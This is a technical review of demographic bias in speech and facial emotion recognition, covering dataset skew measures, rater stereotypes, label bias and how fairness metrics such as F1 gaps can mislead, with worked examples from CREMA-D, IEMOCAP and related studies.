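One measure of representational bias is the effective number of species, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each group's share of the examples. It gives the number of equally large groups that would be just as diverse. CREMA-D's clips score 2.00 out of 2 for gender and 2.25 out of 3 for race. The score depends on which groups are listed. For example, CREMA-D's actors include Hispanic people, but Lin, Chou and Lee use three race categories, none of which is for Hispanic people.

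For stereotypical bias, Cramér's V measures the association between group and emotion across a whole dataset, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Ducher's Z measures the association between one group and one emotion. It takes the observed number of examples, subtracts the number expected if group and emotion were unrelated, and divides the result by the largest difference possible in that direction. Z ranges from −1, when the group is as under-represented in the emotion as it could be, to 1, when it is as over-represented as it could be. In the invented corpus, Z for women and happiness is 0.60.

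Dominguez-Catena and colleagues prefer Z to a measure based on mutual information because of how the two score gaps like those in one face dataset, where no one over 70 was labelled as disgusted and very few were labelled as fearful. These gaps are almost equally bad, but the mutual information measure scored them −1 and −0.22, while Z scored them −1 and −0.9.

### A worked value from CREMA-D

Lin, Chou and Lee give counts by gender and emotion for one of their test sets, which they left unaltered. It has 899 clips with a majority label based on voice alone. The values of Z are calculated here from their counts.

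| | Angry | Disgust | Fear | Happy | Neutral | Sad | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's clips | 102 | 41 | 55 | 35 | 263 | 35 | 531 |
| Men's clips | 58 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 250 | 7 | 368 |
| Z for women | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.27 | −0.25 | 0.59 | |

Men spoke 368 of the 899 clips, and raters called 513 of the 899 neutral. If gender and label were unrelated, 368 × 513 / 899, or 210, of the men's clips would be neutral, but 250 are. The maximum possible is 368, so Z for men and "neutral" is (250 − 210) / (368 − 210), or 0.25. With only two groups, the women's Z is always the men's with the sign reversed.

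Women are over-represented in every emotion except neutral, and most strongly in sadness. Cramér's V for the whole table is 0.20, a medium association by the thresholds of Dominguez-Catena and colleagues.

Listeners called 68 per cent of the men's clips neutral and 50 per cent of the women's. The directors asked men and women for the same six emotions, so casting and subject matter can't have produced this difference. Either the men put less emotion into their voices or listeners heard less in them. The sample is small, with about seven men and eleven women in the test set, so a few restrained actors could account for much of the difference. The table also omits 564 clips because no emotion received a majority of votes.

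A table like this can show that a shortcut is available, but not whether a model uses it. A model trained on clips with the same skew could lower its error slightly by favouring "neutral" for male speakers. Whether it does so depends on the model and its training. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) did find in *Emo-bias* that models' gender gaps follow the skew of their training data, more closely for acted corpora than for podcasts. An even table doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Men and women could have identical shares of every emotion while older women had far more of the sad clips than younger ones, and most speech corpora lack the age data needed to check this.

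### Faces on the web

Face datasets have the same faults as speech corpora, and researchers have measured them more thoroughly. In the 20 datasets that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues studied, race was the most unevenly represented trait and gender the least. Datasets photographed in laboratories were the least diverse, largely because, like IEMOCAP, they contain few people. JAFFE, an extreme case, shows only ten Japanese women. None of the 20 had a strong stereotypical bias by the paper's thresholds.

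The same team then studied LAION-5B, a much larger collection of billions of captioned images from the web, which developers use to train image generators. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million of its image links, of which 464,161 still worked, and found 79,902 usable faces. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a third, Emo-AffectNet, labelled the expression.

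Men were over-represented in "anger", with a Z of 0.42, and women in "happiness", with a Z of 0.19. A Z of 0.42 means that if 60 per cent of all the faces were men's, about 77 per cent of the angry ones would be. In the CREMA-D test set, by contrast, women are slightly over-represented in the angry clips. A face model trained on the first dataset and a voice model trained on CREMA-D could therefore learn opposite associations between gender and anger.

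The results for race are much weaker, and the paper calls them subtle and dependent on the model. FairFace classified more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did, and the two gave different results on whether Black women were under-represented. Indian faces were rarer than expected in "fear" and "surprise", and Latino faces in "anger" and "sadness". DeepFace labels race correctly in 68 per cent of FairFace's test images, and classification errors by such a tool could easily produce effects this small.

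### Measuring bias with biased tools

The LAION-5B audit has a more serious problem than noise, because its tools were trained on the same kind of data that it examines. Emo-AffectNet learned from several existing expression datasets, and it correctly labels 66.4 per cent of AffectNet's test images. If those datasets overrepresent angry men, the model may label a stern man angry and an equally stern woman neutral. An audit that relies on it would then find more anger in men even in a collection where men and women look equally stern.

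The audit's precautions don't address this problem. The gender results hold for both FairFace and DeepFace, but both sets of results use emotion labels from the same expression program. The confidence interval around 0.42 is narrow, from 0.40 to 0.43, but it comes from resampling the same faces with the same labels, so it reflects sampling variation and not errors in the labels. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that separating the bias of the dataset from that of the tools would require self-reported demographics or human labels. Human labels would bring in the raters' own stereotypes.

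Their earlier study of 20 datasets is less exposed to this problem. It also used FairFace to estimate the demographics of the people pictured, but it took the emotion labels from the datasets themselves. A model would learn from those labels, so they are the right thing to count when looking for shortcuts in training data, even where they are wrong about the person.

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, avoided some of the circularity by looking at the images themselves. They drew 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, two popular collections of faces from the web, with equal numbers for each emotion, and judged 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet images and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB images to be posed. The signs included a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, and bright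 artificial light on someone facing the camera. These clues are rough, since a person can smile sincerely in a studio, but they suggest that collections described as natural contain many posed expressions.

Only 4 per cent of the sampled people had the darkest skin tones. Khan and Stinson wanted to check whether the datasets' human labels were stereotyped for this group, but they had too few images. Representational bias can thus hide stereotypical bias, since a few dozen faces are not enough to measure how a group's emotions are distributed.

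They also ran two models, one trained on each dataset, on FairFace's photographs. Among the people to whom the models assigned a negative emotion, 23.4 per cent of those seen as White were smiling, compared with 33 per cent of those seen as Black and 37.7 per cent of those seen as Southeast Asian. The rates for people seen as Latino or Middle Eastern did not differ significantly from the rate for people seen as White. These are shares of the negative predictions. The share of smiling people whom the models misread would be more informative, because a group that smiles more often in FairFace's photographs will have more smiling faces among its negative predictions even when the model treats every group alike.

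### Faces made to order

Researchers can prompt an image generator with an emotion and see which people it depicts. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) prompted four Western and four Chinese models for photorealistic portraits of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or of a person with no emotion specified. They collected 56,000 faces and used FairFace to estimate gender, race and age.

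In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80 per cent of the generated faces. Young Black women appeared in 1.3 per cent of images, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce. Prompts for negative emotions shifted the output towards White, middle-aged men in both Chinese and Western models. Replacing emotion words with near-synonyms, such as "unhappy" for "sad", gave similar results, as did prompting the Chinese models in Chinese.

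This design needs no expression classifier because the prompt specifies the emotion. FairFace could still mistake a scowling woman for a man, so Wei and colleagues tested it on generated faces whose gender they had specified. It recognised at least 97 per cent of each gender under every emotion. That result is reassuring, but the test was somewhat easy, since a model told to draw a woman may draw a more obviously feminine face than one told to draw a sad person.

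The shift towards men for anger agrees with the LAION-5B audit, but Wei and colleagues did not trace it to any particular training set. They note that the shift for sadness and fear differs from the usual human stereotypes. It also differs from the CREMA-D test set, where women spoke 35 of the 42 sad clips.

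## Experiments on how people judge emotion across groups

The CREMA-D counts could not show whether the male actors put less emotion into their voices or listeners heard less in them. Psychologists separate these explanations by presenting the same scowl or tone of voice with different apparent speakers and checking whether the judgments change.

### One expression on different faces and voices

In *EmoSex* (2023), Korb, Mikus and colleagues built a grid of 121 computer-generated faces that vary in 11 levels from happy to angry and in 11 levels from female to male. Thirty-five people rated the emotion of each face by moving a cursor along a line from happy (1) to angry (101). Each step towards anger raised the rating by 7.43 points. Each step towards a male face raised it by 1.30 points, although nobody had asked the participants to consider sex.

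The same expression looked about 13 points angrier on the most male face than on the most female one, ten steps away. Moving the expression 1.75 steps towards anger has the same effect. The effect of the face's sex was 1.39 points per step larger for the most ambiguous blends of happiness and anger than for clearly happy or angry expressions.

The team found the same pattern in two further preregistered experiments. In one, 108 students saw each face for a second and chose between "happy" and "angry". In the other, 72 people rated vocal sounds blended to vary from male to female and from happy to angry, and they too associated male voices with anger and female voices with happiness.

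The cause is less clear. A low brow is typical of men and also part of a scowl, so a man's face may resemble an angry one even at rest. This resemblance can't explain experiments in which only a label changed. Korb and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment by Condry and Condry, in which people judging an infant's ambiguous reactions saw anger more often when the experimenters called the baby a boy, and fear more often when they called it a girl.

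Facial expression also affects how people judge sex. *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* (2015) found that anger made people, even five- and six-year-olds, more inclined to call a face male. But the same paper reports an earlier experiment in which androgynous faces looked angrier with a woman's hairline than with a man's, perhaps because viewers expect anger less from women and so find it more striking. Stereotypes can therefore raise or lower ratings of an emotion.

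Stereotypes influence judgments most when expressions are ambiguous. Labeling by majority rule discards many ambiguous clips, which may weaken the influence of stereotypes on a corpus. But when most raters share a stereotype, it can also give an ambiguous clip a clear majority, which keeps the clip in the corpus.

### Race and perceived anger

Amy Halberstadt, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and her colleagues found that prospective teachers misread Black children's faces as angry more often than White children's. In an earlier study, publicised in 2018, her team asked 40 prospective teachers to identify the emotions in 20 faces of Black and White men and women. With so few faces, one unusually stern photograph could sway the result for its group. Photographs of different people also never show exactly the same expression, so such studies need an independent standard for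 what each face expresses.

A bias in naming emotions does not necessarily appear in other tasks. In *Race Guides Attention in Visual Search* (2016), 78 participants searched displays of four or eight faces for an angry one. They found angry Black men no faster than angry White men, and each additional face slowed the search by 86 milliseconds whether the target was Black or White. This was despite the participants, on average, associating Black people with negative words in a separate test. The experiment measured how quickly people find an angry face, so it provides little evidence about how they label a neutral one.

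There is less evidence on voices. *Sounding Like a Stereotype* (Weissler and Boland, 2019) tested the "angry Black woman" stereotype with recordings of two women from San Diego, a Black speaker of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and a White speaker of mainstream American English. Each recorded 24 words without emotional meaning, such as "galaxy" and "pineapple", in a happy, a neutral and an angry tone. One hundred American listeners each heard 24 recordings, four for every combination of speaker and tone, and chose the speaker's race and mood.

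| Tone of the recording | Listeners chose "angry": White speaker | Listeners chose "angry": Black speaker | Listeners chose "happy": White speaker | Listeners chose "happy": Black speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 2% | 7% | 93.5% | 68% |
| Neutral | 14% | 16% | 6% | 7% |
| Angry | 42% | 23% | 21% | 7% |

Weissler and Boland report no support for the prediction that listeners would apply the stereotype and hear more anger in the Black speaker's neutral words than in the White speaker's. The difference was two percentage points. Listeners also recognised anger less often in the Black speaker's angry recordings than in the White speaker's. However, tone did influence perceived race. Listeners were most likely to call the White speaker White when she sounded happy, and the Black speaker Black when she sounded neutral or angry.

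This null result is weak evidence that the stereotype has no effect, because listeners tended to call both women White, and a stereotype about Black women is unlikely to affect a listener who believes the speaker is White. Listeners also tended to call both women White when Weissler and Boland repeated the study in person with undergraduates. With one speaker per race, the 19-point difference in recognised anger may reflect only how these two women sounded when they acted angry. Some listeners also guessed the study's purpose. One wrote that it was probably about whether people find Black speakers angrier even when they speak neutrally.

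*Sounding Black* (2021) supports the idea that the listener's belief about the speaker matters. Listeners attributed more stereotypes about Black Americans to voices that sounded more stereotypically Black, but only if they believed the speaker was a Black American. The pattern reversed for speakers they perceived as not Black. These were judgments about a person's traits, so they don't show that the same listeners would mislabel the emotion in a clip.

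Research on foreign accents, summarised by the European Association of Social Psychology, found weak stereotypes about emotion. Participants thought that speakers with a Hispanic accent were more emotional in general. They associated an Arabic accent with both happiness and anger, and a Russian accent mostly with anger. The researchers did not find these differences compelling, and participants did not consistently rate speakers with non-standard accents as more susceptible to any emotion.

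Experiments provide good evidence that stereotypes about sex affect how people judge emotion in faces, and some evidence that they do so for voices. The voice experiments on race have so far been too small, or their manipulations too weak, to show whether a speaker's race leads raters to hear anger that is not there.

### How differences between raters enter the labels

Judgements of emotion also vary with the listener's age and gender. Trinite, Zdanovica and colleagues (2024), in *The role of the age and gender*, played 270 recordings by ten actors to 32 listeners, who labelled each as neutral, happy or angry. Older listeners were worse at recognising happiness and anger but better at recognising neutral speech, a pattern consistent with choosing "neutral" more often. A corpus labelled by younger listeners could therefore contain more anger labels than the same recordings labelled by older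 ones. Women rated the emotions as more intense than men did, although Mandarin-speaking listeners in similar research showed the opposite. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that women generally recognise vocal emotion more accurately than men.

The clearest evidence of such differences in a training corpus comes from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues with only six raters, two men and four women. In *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, Chien and Lee (2023) compared the label the men agreed on and the label the women agreed on for each clip with the label the whole panel voted for.

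| Voted label | Clips | Men's consensus matches it | Women's consensus matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,706 | 90.0% | 34.8% |
| Happiness | 1,633 | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Anger | 1,099 | 90.8% | 50.8% |
| Sadness | 1,080 | 85.8% | 53.8% |
| Frustration | 1,844 | 29.2% | 75.7% |
| All | 7,362 | 80.7% | 59.9% |

The men and the women gave different labels to 4,324 of the clips, or 59 per cent. On these clips, the voted label matched the men's label about twice as often as the women's. The women gave a label other than neutral to most clips whose voted label is neutral, so a model trained on the voted labels learns to label these clips as the men did.

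It is strange that two men outweighed four women, and Chien and Lee do not explain it. Some clips had only three raters, so perhaps both men and one woman often rated the same clip, and the men formed the majority when they agreed. The table also can't show how men in general hear emotion, because it includes only two men.

Chien and Lee's later paper, *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness* (2024), made the same comparison for BIIC-Podcast, the Taiwanese Mandarin corpus, which had 89 raters. Men and women still differed on half of the 61,469 clips, but the voted label matched the men's judgement on 56 per cent of these and the women's on 44 per cent. On most disputed clips labelled sad or happy, the voted label matched the men's judgement in IEMOCAP and the women's in BIIC-Podcast.

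The paper also measures agreement among individual raters with Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. If gender were the main source of disagreement, raters of the same gender would agree much more than the whole panel does. In IEMOCAP, kappa was 0.446 for the panel, 0.467 for the men and 0.434 for the women. In BIIC-Podcast, the corresponding values were 0.421, 0.372 and 0.413. Chien and Lee read the slightly higher kappa among the IEMOCAP men as a sign that gender is the primary cause of bias in that corpus, but a difference of 0.02 based on two men is weak evidence. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences between individuals.

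Whether a model appears fair to male and female speakers can depend on whose labels are treated as correct. Suppose male raters label 40 of 100 clips from women and 40 of 100 clips from men as happy. Female raters agree on those 80 and label 20 more of the women's clips as happy. A model that reproduces the male raters' labels has no true positive rate gap when scored against those labels. When scored against the female raters' labels, it detects 40 of the women's 60 happy clips and all 40 of the men's, a gap of 0.33.

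### Removing the rater's gender from a model

Chien and Lee proposed a method with two stages. The first trains a network to turn each recording into a representation that predicts the voted emotion but reveals as little as possible about whether the label reflects men's or women's perception. It minimises

L = L₁ − L_A + αL_D

L₁ is the ordinary error in predicting the emotion. L_A is the error of a second classifier, trained to predict the rater's gender from the representation. L_A has a minus sign, so the network's total loss falls as that classifier's error rises. L_D is the Wasserstein distance between the representations associated with men's and women's labels, roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and α is its weight.

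The second stage reintroduces the difference between male and female raters. It takes the first stage's representation, gives each clip one label from the men and one from the women, and trains with a triplet loss, which pulls together examples with the same rater gender and pushes apart examples with different ones. A user can then choose a "male" reading of a clip, a "female" reading or the gender-free output of the first stage.

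Chien and Lee compared the first stage with an ordinary network. They measured F1 on the clips where men and women had agreed. On the disputed clips they measured parity, using a score that is 0 when predictions do not depend on the rater's gender.

| | Parity score, ordinary network | Parity score, first stage | F1 on agreed clips, ordinary network | F1 on agreed clips, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
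| Neutral | 0.650 | 0.350 | 79.07 | 77.10 |
| Happiness | 0.428 | 0.126 | 73.75 | 72.78 |
| Anger | 0.389 | 0.189 | 80.54 | 78.66 |
| Sadness | 0.169 | 0.088 | 88.54 | 80.00 |
| Frustration | 0.626 | 0.448 | 67.61 | 66.82 |

Parity improved for every emotion but remained far from 0 for neutral and frustrated speech. The paper describes the loss of F1 as slight and lists the drops for four emotions, but omits sadness, which lost 8.54 points. On the whole corpus, F1 for neutral speech fell from 77.73 to 68.80. Part of that drop may not reflect worse performance, because the voted label matched the men's perception on 87 per cent of the disputed neutral clips. A model that stops favouring the men's perception therefore has to match the voted labels less often.

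The second stage reproduced each group's labels much better than the ordinary network. F1 rose from 66.52 to 88.30 for the women's anger labels and from 62.17 to 85.16 for the men's frustration labels. Only F1 for the men's sadness labels fell, from 82.04 to 79.16. The switch lets users see that a label depends on who gave it, but the "female" reading reflects the perceptions of four particular women.

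This method constrains only how the model handles the rater's gender, so the model could still use the speaker's gender as a shortcut. Chien and Lee named joint speaker and rater bias as the next problem to address. A constraint covering both speaker and rater would penalise the network for revealing either one's gender, for instance by adding a second opposing classifier and distance term for speakers. Because L₁ would still reward agreement with the voted labels, it would conflict with this constraint wherever those labels depend on the speaker's gender.

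Group fairness constraints can also make a model less fair to individuals. In 2024, Chien and Lee varied the share of disputed clips that they used to remove gender information. As the share rose, group parity improved, but the model treated similar clips less consistently, particularly once the share passed 70 per cent. The consistency score generally fell by less than 4 per cent in IEMOCAP but by up to around 20 per cent in BIIC-Podcast, which has many more raters and so more individual variation.

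### When the labels carry the stereotype

If male and female raters share a bias, comparing their ratings will not reveal it, and it distorts testing as well as training. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 clips, 40 with an angry delivery and 60 with a neutral one. Raters recognise all the angry deliveries but also call 12 of group A's neutral clips angry. One model copies the raters exactly, and another responds only to delivery.

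| | Copies the raters | Responds to delivery alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the raters' labels | 100% | 94% |
| True positive rate gap for anger | 0 | 0.23 |
| Demographic parity gap for anger | 0.12 | 0 |
| Neutral deliveries from group A called angry | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

By the raters' labels, the second model misses 12 of group A's 52 angry clips and none of group B's 40. An auditor would conclude that it is biased and less accurate, and would choose the model with the stereotype instead. No gap calculated from these labels can correct this mistake. The parity gap doesn't use the labels, and it differs between the models, but it is evidence of bias only if we already know that the two groups expressed anger equally often, which nobody knows for a natural corpus.

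*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this effect, which it calls the "biased ruler", in image segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an object and clean labels exist for comparison. The experimenters deliberately corrupted labels and compared the gap between groups measured on the corrupted labels with the gap measured on the clean ones. When they raised the level of corruption from 50 to 75 per cent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the measured gap shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 per cent, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 per cent. The corrupted labels overstated the gap at the lower level and understated it at the higher one, so adding a fixed amount could not have corrected the measurements.

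Balancing the groups in a dataset does not correct biased labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) trained a model on medical scans with balanced age groups but biased labels, and the training amplified the bias. The same could happen with a speech corpus that has equal numbers of women and men but biased labels.

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) defines label bias as a causal link between a protected attribute and a person's label that the ground truth does not warrant. Detecting it requires isolating the attribute's causal effect from everything correlated with it, which observational data seldom allow. *How to be fair?* (2024) uses label counts to test whether label bias could explain the data, given an assumption about what an unbiased world looks like, for instance that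 all groups have the same true rate of a label. The assumption yields a range of possible true rates for each group. In one example the ranges are 1/3 to 5/6 and 1/6 to 2/3. Because these overlap, biased labeling of an equal world could have produced the data; without an overlap, label bias alone could not have done so. The test can therefore rule out label bias as the sole explanation but cannot confirm it, and for emotion the assumption of equal rates is disputed.

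### Other sources of labels

One proposed remedy is to recruit raters from the speaker's own group, who are assumed to know how the group expresses emotion and not to share outsiders' stereotypes. Li and colleagues found that raters agreed with writers only slightly more when they shared the writers' age group, gender and race. Researchers have also compared in-group and out-group raters of tweets in AAVE. The assumption that in-group raters do not share outsiders' stereotypes looks doubtful for sex. In the face-rating experiment, Korb and colleagues found that the sex of the face influenced women and men equally, so a panel of women would probably still hear or see less anger in women.

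Self-reported emotion labels remove the need for outside raters. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where users tag posts with their own mood. A classifier made a valence error if it called a post positive when the user had chosen a negative mood, or the reverse. The error rate was significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and post valence (positive or negative). For individual mood tags, it was significantly higher for men in 115 of the 144 combinations of classifier and tag, and significantly higher for women in none.

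To test whether people make the same mistake, Smirnov and colleagues used 1,001 written descriptions of emotional events whose writers had named the emotion. They removed the emotion word and asked five outside raters to choose from seven emotions. The raters were wrong about 27.8 per cent of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6 per cent for women's. Majority voting lowered the error rates to 23.4 and 18.2 per cent, but the gap remained. The raters did not know the writers' gender, so the gap need not involve prejudice, and the men may have written less explicitly. A benchmark that treated such raters' labels as correct would conceal the gap.

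Such errors can distort even research that isn't about gender. If a classifier misses 30 per cent of women's sad posts and 37 per cent of men's, it will detect 0.70/0.63 − 1, or 11 per cent, more sadness in a group of women than in an equally sad group of men. Smirnov and colleagues calculated that this false difference exceeds 10 per cent for 48 per cent of the combinations of model and mood tag, and reaches 50 per cent in the worst cases.

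Self-reports depend on people knowing what they feel and labeling it honestly. They also change the task from predicting perceived emotion to predicting felt emotion, so a model may be marked wrong for missing a feeling that the author never put into words. Collecting them requires asking the speaker or writer, which corpus builders who cut clips from published podcasts usually can't do.

Keeping every rater's vote, as Chou recommends, preserves minority perceptions that majority rule discards. *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2024) goes further and models each rater individually. *More Similar than Dissimilar* adapts such a model to a new rater using fewer than 30 labels from that person. This approach assumes that some raters do not share the stereotype. If four of five raters hear anger in a firm tone from one group and one of five hears it from another, the training targets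 are 0.8 and 0.2, and the model learns the difference just as it would from majority labels. Developers still have to decide whose perception the finished product should output.

Measuring the raters' bias would be a more direct approach. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness often concede that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. It adapts signal detection theory from psychology, which separates how well a rater can tell two categories apart from how readily the rater chooses one of them. The method needs known answers, which podcasts lack. Acted corpora do record the emotion that each actor was asked for, but CREMA-D's listeners missed it more often than not, so the requested emotion is a poor standard for judging raters. Blended voices like those of Korb and colleagues would work better, because the experimenter sets the expression and the sex separately.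 A corpus builder could mix some into each rater's queue and measure how much more often the rater chooses "angry" when only the sex of the voice changes. This assumes that people judge artificial clips as they judge real ones.

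## Accuracy gaps between groups in trained speech models

Researchers who audit trained speech models usually treat the raters' labels as correct, including any stereotypes in them, and test whether a model matches those labels equally well for different groups of speakers. The results depend heavily on the corpus and the metric.

### Ninety-six models on six corpora

*Emo-bias* reports the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 15 pretrained speech models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, as well as FBank, a classical representation of sound that records the energy in each frequency band over time. Lin and colleagues trained the same small classifier on top of each, separately for each of six corpora, which produced 96 SER models. Four of the corpora are in English (CREMA-D, IEMOCAP, MSP-IMPROV and MSP-Podcast) and two are in Mandarin (BIIC-Podcast and NNIME, a collection of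 acted dialogue).

For each clip, each classifier gave every one of the corpus's n emotions a share of the total, and an emotion counted as predicted if its share exceeded 1/n. Lin and colleagues calculated F1 separately for women's and men's clips and took the difference.

Overall, the models did slightly better on women. In the nine models with detailed results, macro-F1 was typically one to three points higher for women, though it was about equal on MSP-Podcast. The differences were much larger for some single emotions. On BIIC-Podcast, F1 for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men, and F1 for happy speech was about 29 points higher for women. On MSP-Podcast, which uses the same eight emotions, those gaps were only about 3 and 2 points, and the largest gap was for anger, where F1 was about 9 points higher for women.

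The choice of pretrained model affected the gaps much less than the corpus did. All nine models had nearly the same neutral gap on BIIC-Podcast, and the average gap per emotion across the six corpora ranged only from 4.9 to 6.3 points for the 15 pretrained models. FBank had a gap of 2.7 points, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its poor accuracy. A model with low accuracy for every group can only have a small gap between groups. On BIIC-Podcast, the gap for disgust was 0 for all nine models, probably because none recognised disgust in anyone.

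To explain the F1 gaps, Lin and colleagues correlated them with the gender skew of the training labels, using one data point per emotion. They measured the skew by subtracting each emotion's share of the men's training labels from its share of the women's. The averages and the last column in this table are calculated here from their results.

| Corpus | Type | Emotions | Correlation across 16 models | Average | Needed for significance at 5% |
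|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | Acted | 4 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| CREMA-D | Acted | 6 | 0.62 to 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| IEMOCAP | Acted | 9 | 0.41 to 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NNIME | Acted | 11 | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| BIIC-Podcast | Natural | 8 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural | 8 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

They concluded that the distribution of emotions in the training data strongly affects gender bias. Gender associations inside the pretrained models, which they measured with embedding tests, had little effect.

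The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. MSP-IMPROV has the highest average correlation, but each one is calculated from four points, and only 2 of the 16 models have correlations above the 0.95 needed for significance. No model reaches significance on either podcast corpus. The models' results are also not independent, because the models share the same training skew and test clips.

### How F1 gaps arise without bias

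There is a more basic problem with F1, which depends on how common an emotion is in the test clips. Let p be the share of clips that raters labelled happy, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, meaning the share of the other clips that the model wrongly calls happy. Then

F1 = 2pt / (p + pt + (1 − p)f)

For a model with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, F1 simplifies to 8p / (8p + 1). If half of the women's clips and a fifth of the men's clips are happy, F1 is 0.80 for women and 0.62 for men. This gap of 18 points appears even though the model has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups.

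In the worked example with the 80-to-20 skew, F1 for happiness is 22 points higher for women than for men in the model that ignores gender, and 24 points higher in the model that uses it. These gaps are similar even though the true positive rate gap is 0 for the first model and 33 points for the second.

Prevalence alone can also produce the kind of correlation that Lin and colleagues found. The table below applies the formula to the 899 CREMA-D test clips that Lin, Chou and Lee counted by gender and emotion. It assumes a model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for every emotion in both genders.

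| | Angry | Disgust | Fear | Happy | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women's clips | 19.2% | 7.7% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 49.5% | 6.6% |
| Share of men's clips | 15.8% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 67.9% | 1.9% |
| F1 gap, women minus men | 4.8 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.9 | −4.6 | 21.3 |

The correlation between the difference in shares and the F1 gap is 0.82, higher than the average of 0.77 for real models on CREMA-D. With rates of 0.6 and 0.1 instead, the correlation is 0.71. A model that does not use gender can therefore produce a correlation as strong as the one in *Emo-bias*.

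The calculation doesn't prove that prevalence explains the gaps Lin and colleagues found, because it uses one test set and majority labels, whereas they trained on the full distribution of votes. It also predicts some of the gaps badly. For example, their models scored about 4 points higher on men's disgust than on women's, but prevalence predicts a score 10 points higher for women.

Their measure of skew makes the two explanations harder to separate. For corpora where every clip is tested in turn, they calculated the skew from the whole corpus, so the "training" skew is also the skew of the test clips. Researchers usually test the small acted corpora this way, which may partly explain why they had higher correlations than the podcasts.

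For BIIC-Podcast, a difference in prevalence between women and men could explain a 29-point gap only if it were extreme. Under the first set of rates, happy speech would have to make up about 50 per cent of the women's test clips and 13 per cent of the men's. Lin and colleagues do not give the actual shares.

One alternative is unweighted average recall, which *Is It Still Fair?* uses. For a single emotion, it averages recall on clips with that emotion and recall on clips without it, so the emotion's prevalence doesn't affect the score. The study trained models on MSP-Podcast and adapted them to BIIC-Podcast by three methods. On BIIC-Podcast, the score for neutral speech was 7 to 14 points higher for men with all three methods, in line with *Emo-bias*. The score for happiness was 13 points higher for women with one method but 17 and 6 points higher for men with the other two.

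These gaps also vary a lot between experiments. The study lists one of its models in two tables, and the model's recall for neutral speech on BIIC-Podcast is 8 points higher for men in one and 9 points higher for women in the other. Differences of this size are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much they change when researchers repeat the training.

Average recall can also hide a model's use of gender. In the worked example, the model that uses gender does better on happy women and angry men, yet its average recall is 79 per cent for both genders. Auditors therefore need to report recall separately for happy clips and other clips. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes an evaluation that does this by reporting gender gaps in true and false positive rates alongside macro-F1.

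### Sex, age and race in CREMA-D

In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) propose a measure called Weighted Attribute Fairness, which does not use F1. They fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D and calculated an error for every clip and emotion. The error is −ln(q) if the emotion is the clip's label and −ln(1 − q) otherwise, where q is the probability the model gave that emotion. For example, a clip labelled happy has an error of 0.29 for happiness if the model gives happiness a probability of 75 per cent, and 1.39 if it gives 25 per cent.

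They then trained a small second network to predict these errors from the speaker's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, together with 100 numbers from the speech model's representation of the clip. They coded each trait as 1 or −1, with 1 for men, people aged 20 to 35, Caucasian speakers and non-Hispanic speakers. The weight on each trait is its score. A positive score means larger errors for the group coded 1, and 0 means the trait makes no difference.

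| Scores (HuBERT / WavLM) | Sex | Age group | Race | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | −0.004 / −0.025 | 0.041 / 0.030 | −0.075 / −0.060 | −0.005 / −0.007 |
| Disgust | −0.027 / −0.023 | 0.047 / 0.051 | −0.004 / 0.005 | −0.020 / −0.027 |
| Fear | 0.055 / 0.071 | −0.037 / −0.046 | −0.037 / −0.037 | 0.002 / 0.002 |
| Happy | 0.140 / 0.180 | 0.015 / 0.001 | −0.023 / −0.041 | −0.031 / −0.062 |
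| Neutral | −0.057 / −0.058 | 0.071 / 0.059 | 0.080 / 0.080 | 0.017 / −0.005 |
| Sad | −0.068 / −0.073 | 0.040 / 0.053 | 0.039 / 0.045 | 0.041 / 0.036 |

Sex has by far the largest scores, because both models made larger errors in predicting happiness on men's clips. Ogunnubi and colleagues conclude that race and ethnicity contribute only weakly. This is fair for the table as a whole, but for anger and neutral speech, race has a higher absolute score than sex in both models. The models made larger errors in predicting anger on clips from non-Caucasian actors and neutral speech on clips from Caucasian actors. The race variable groups African American and Asian actors together, so the scores cannot show which group accounts for the difference.

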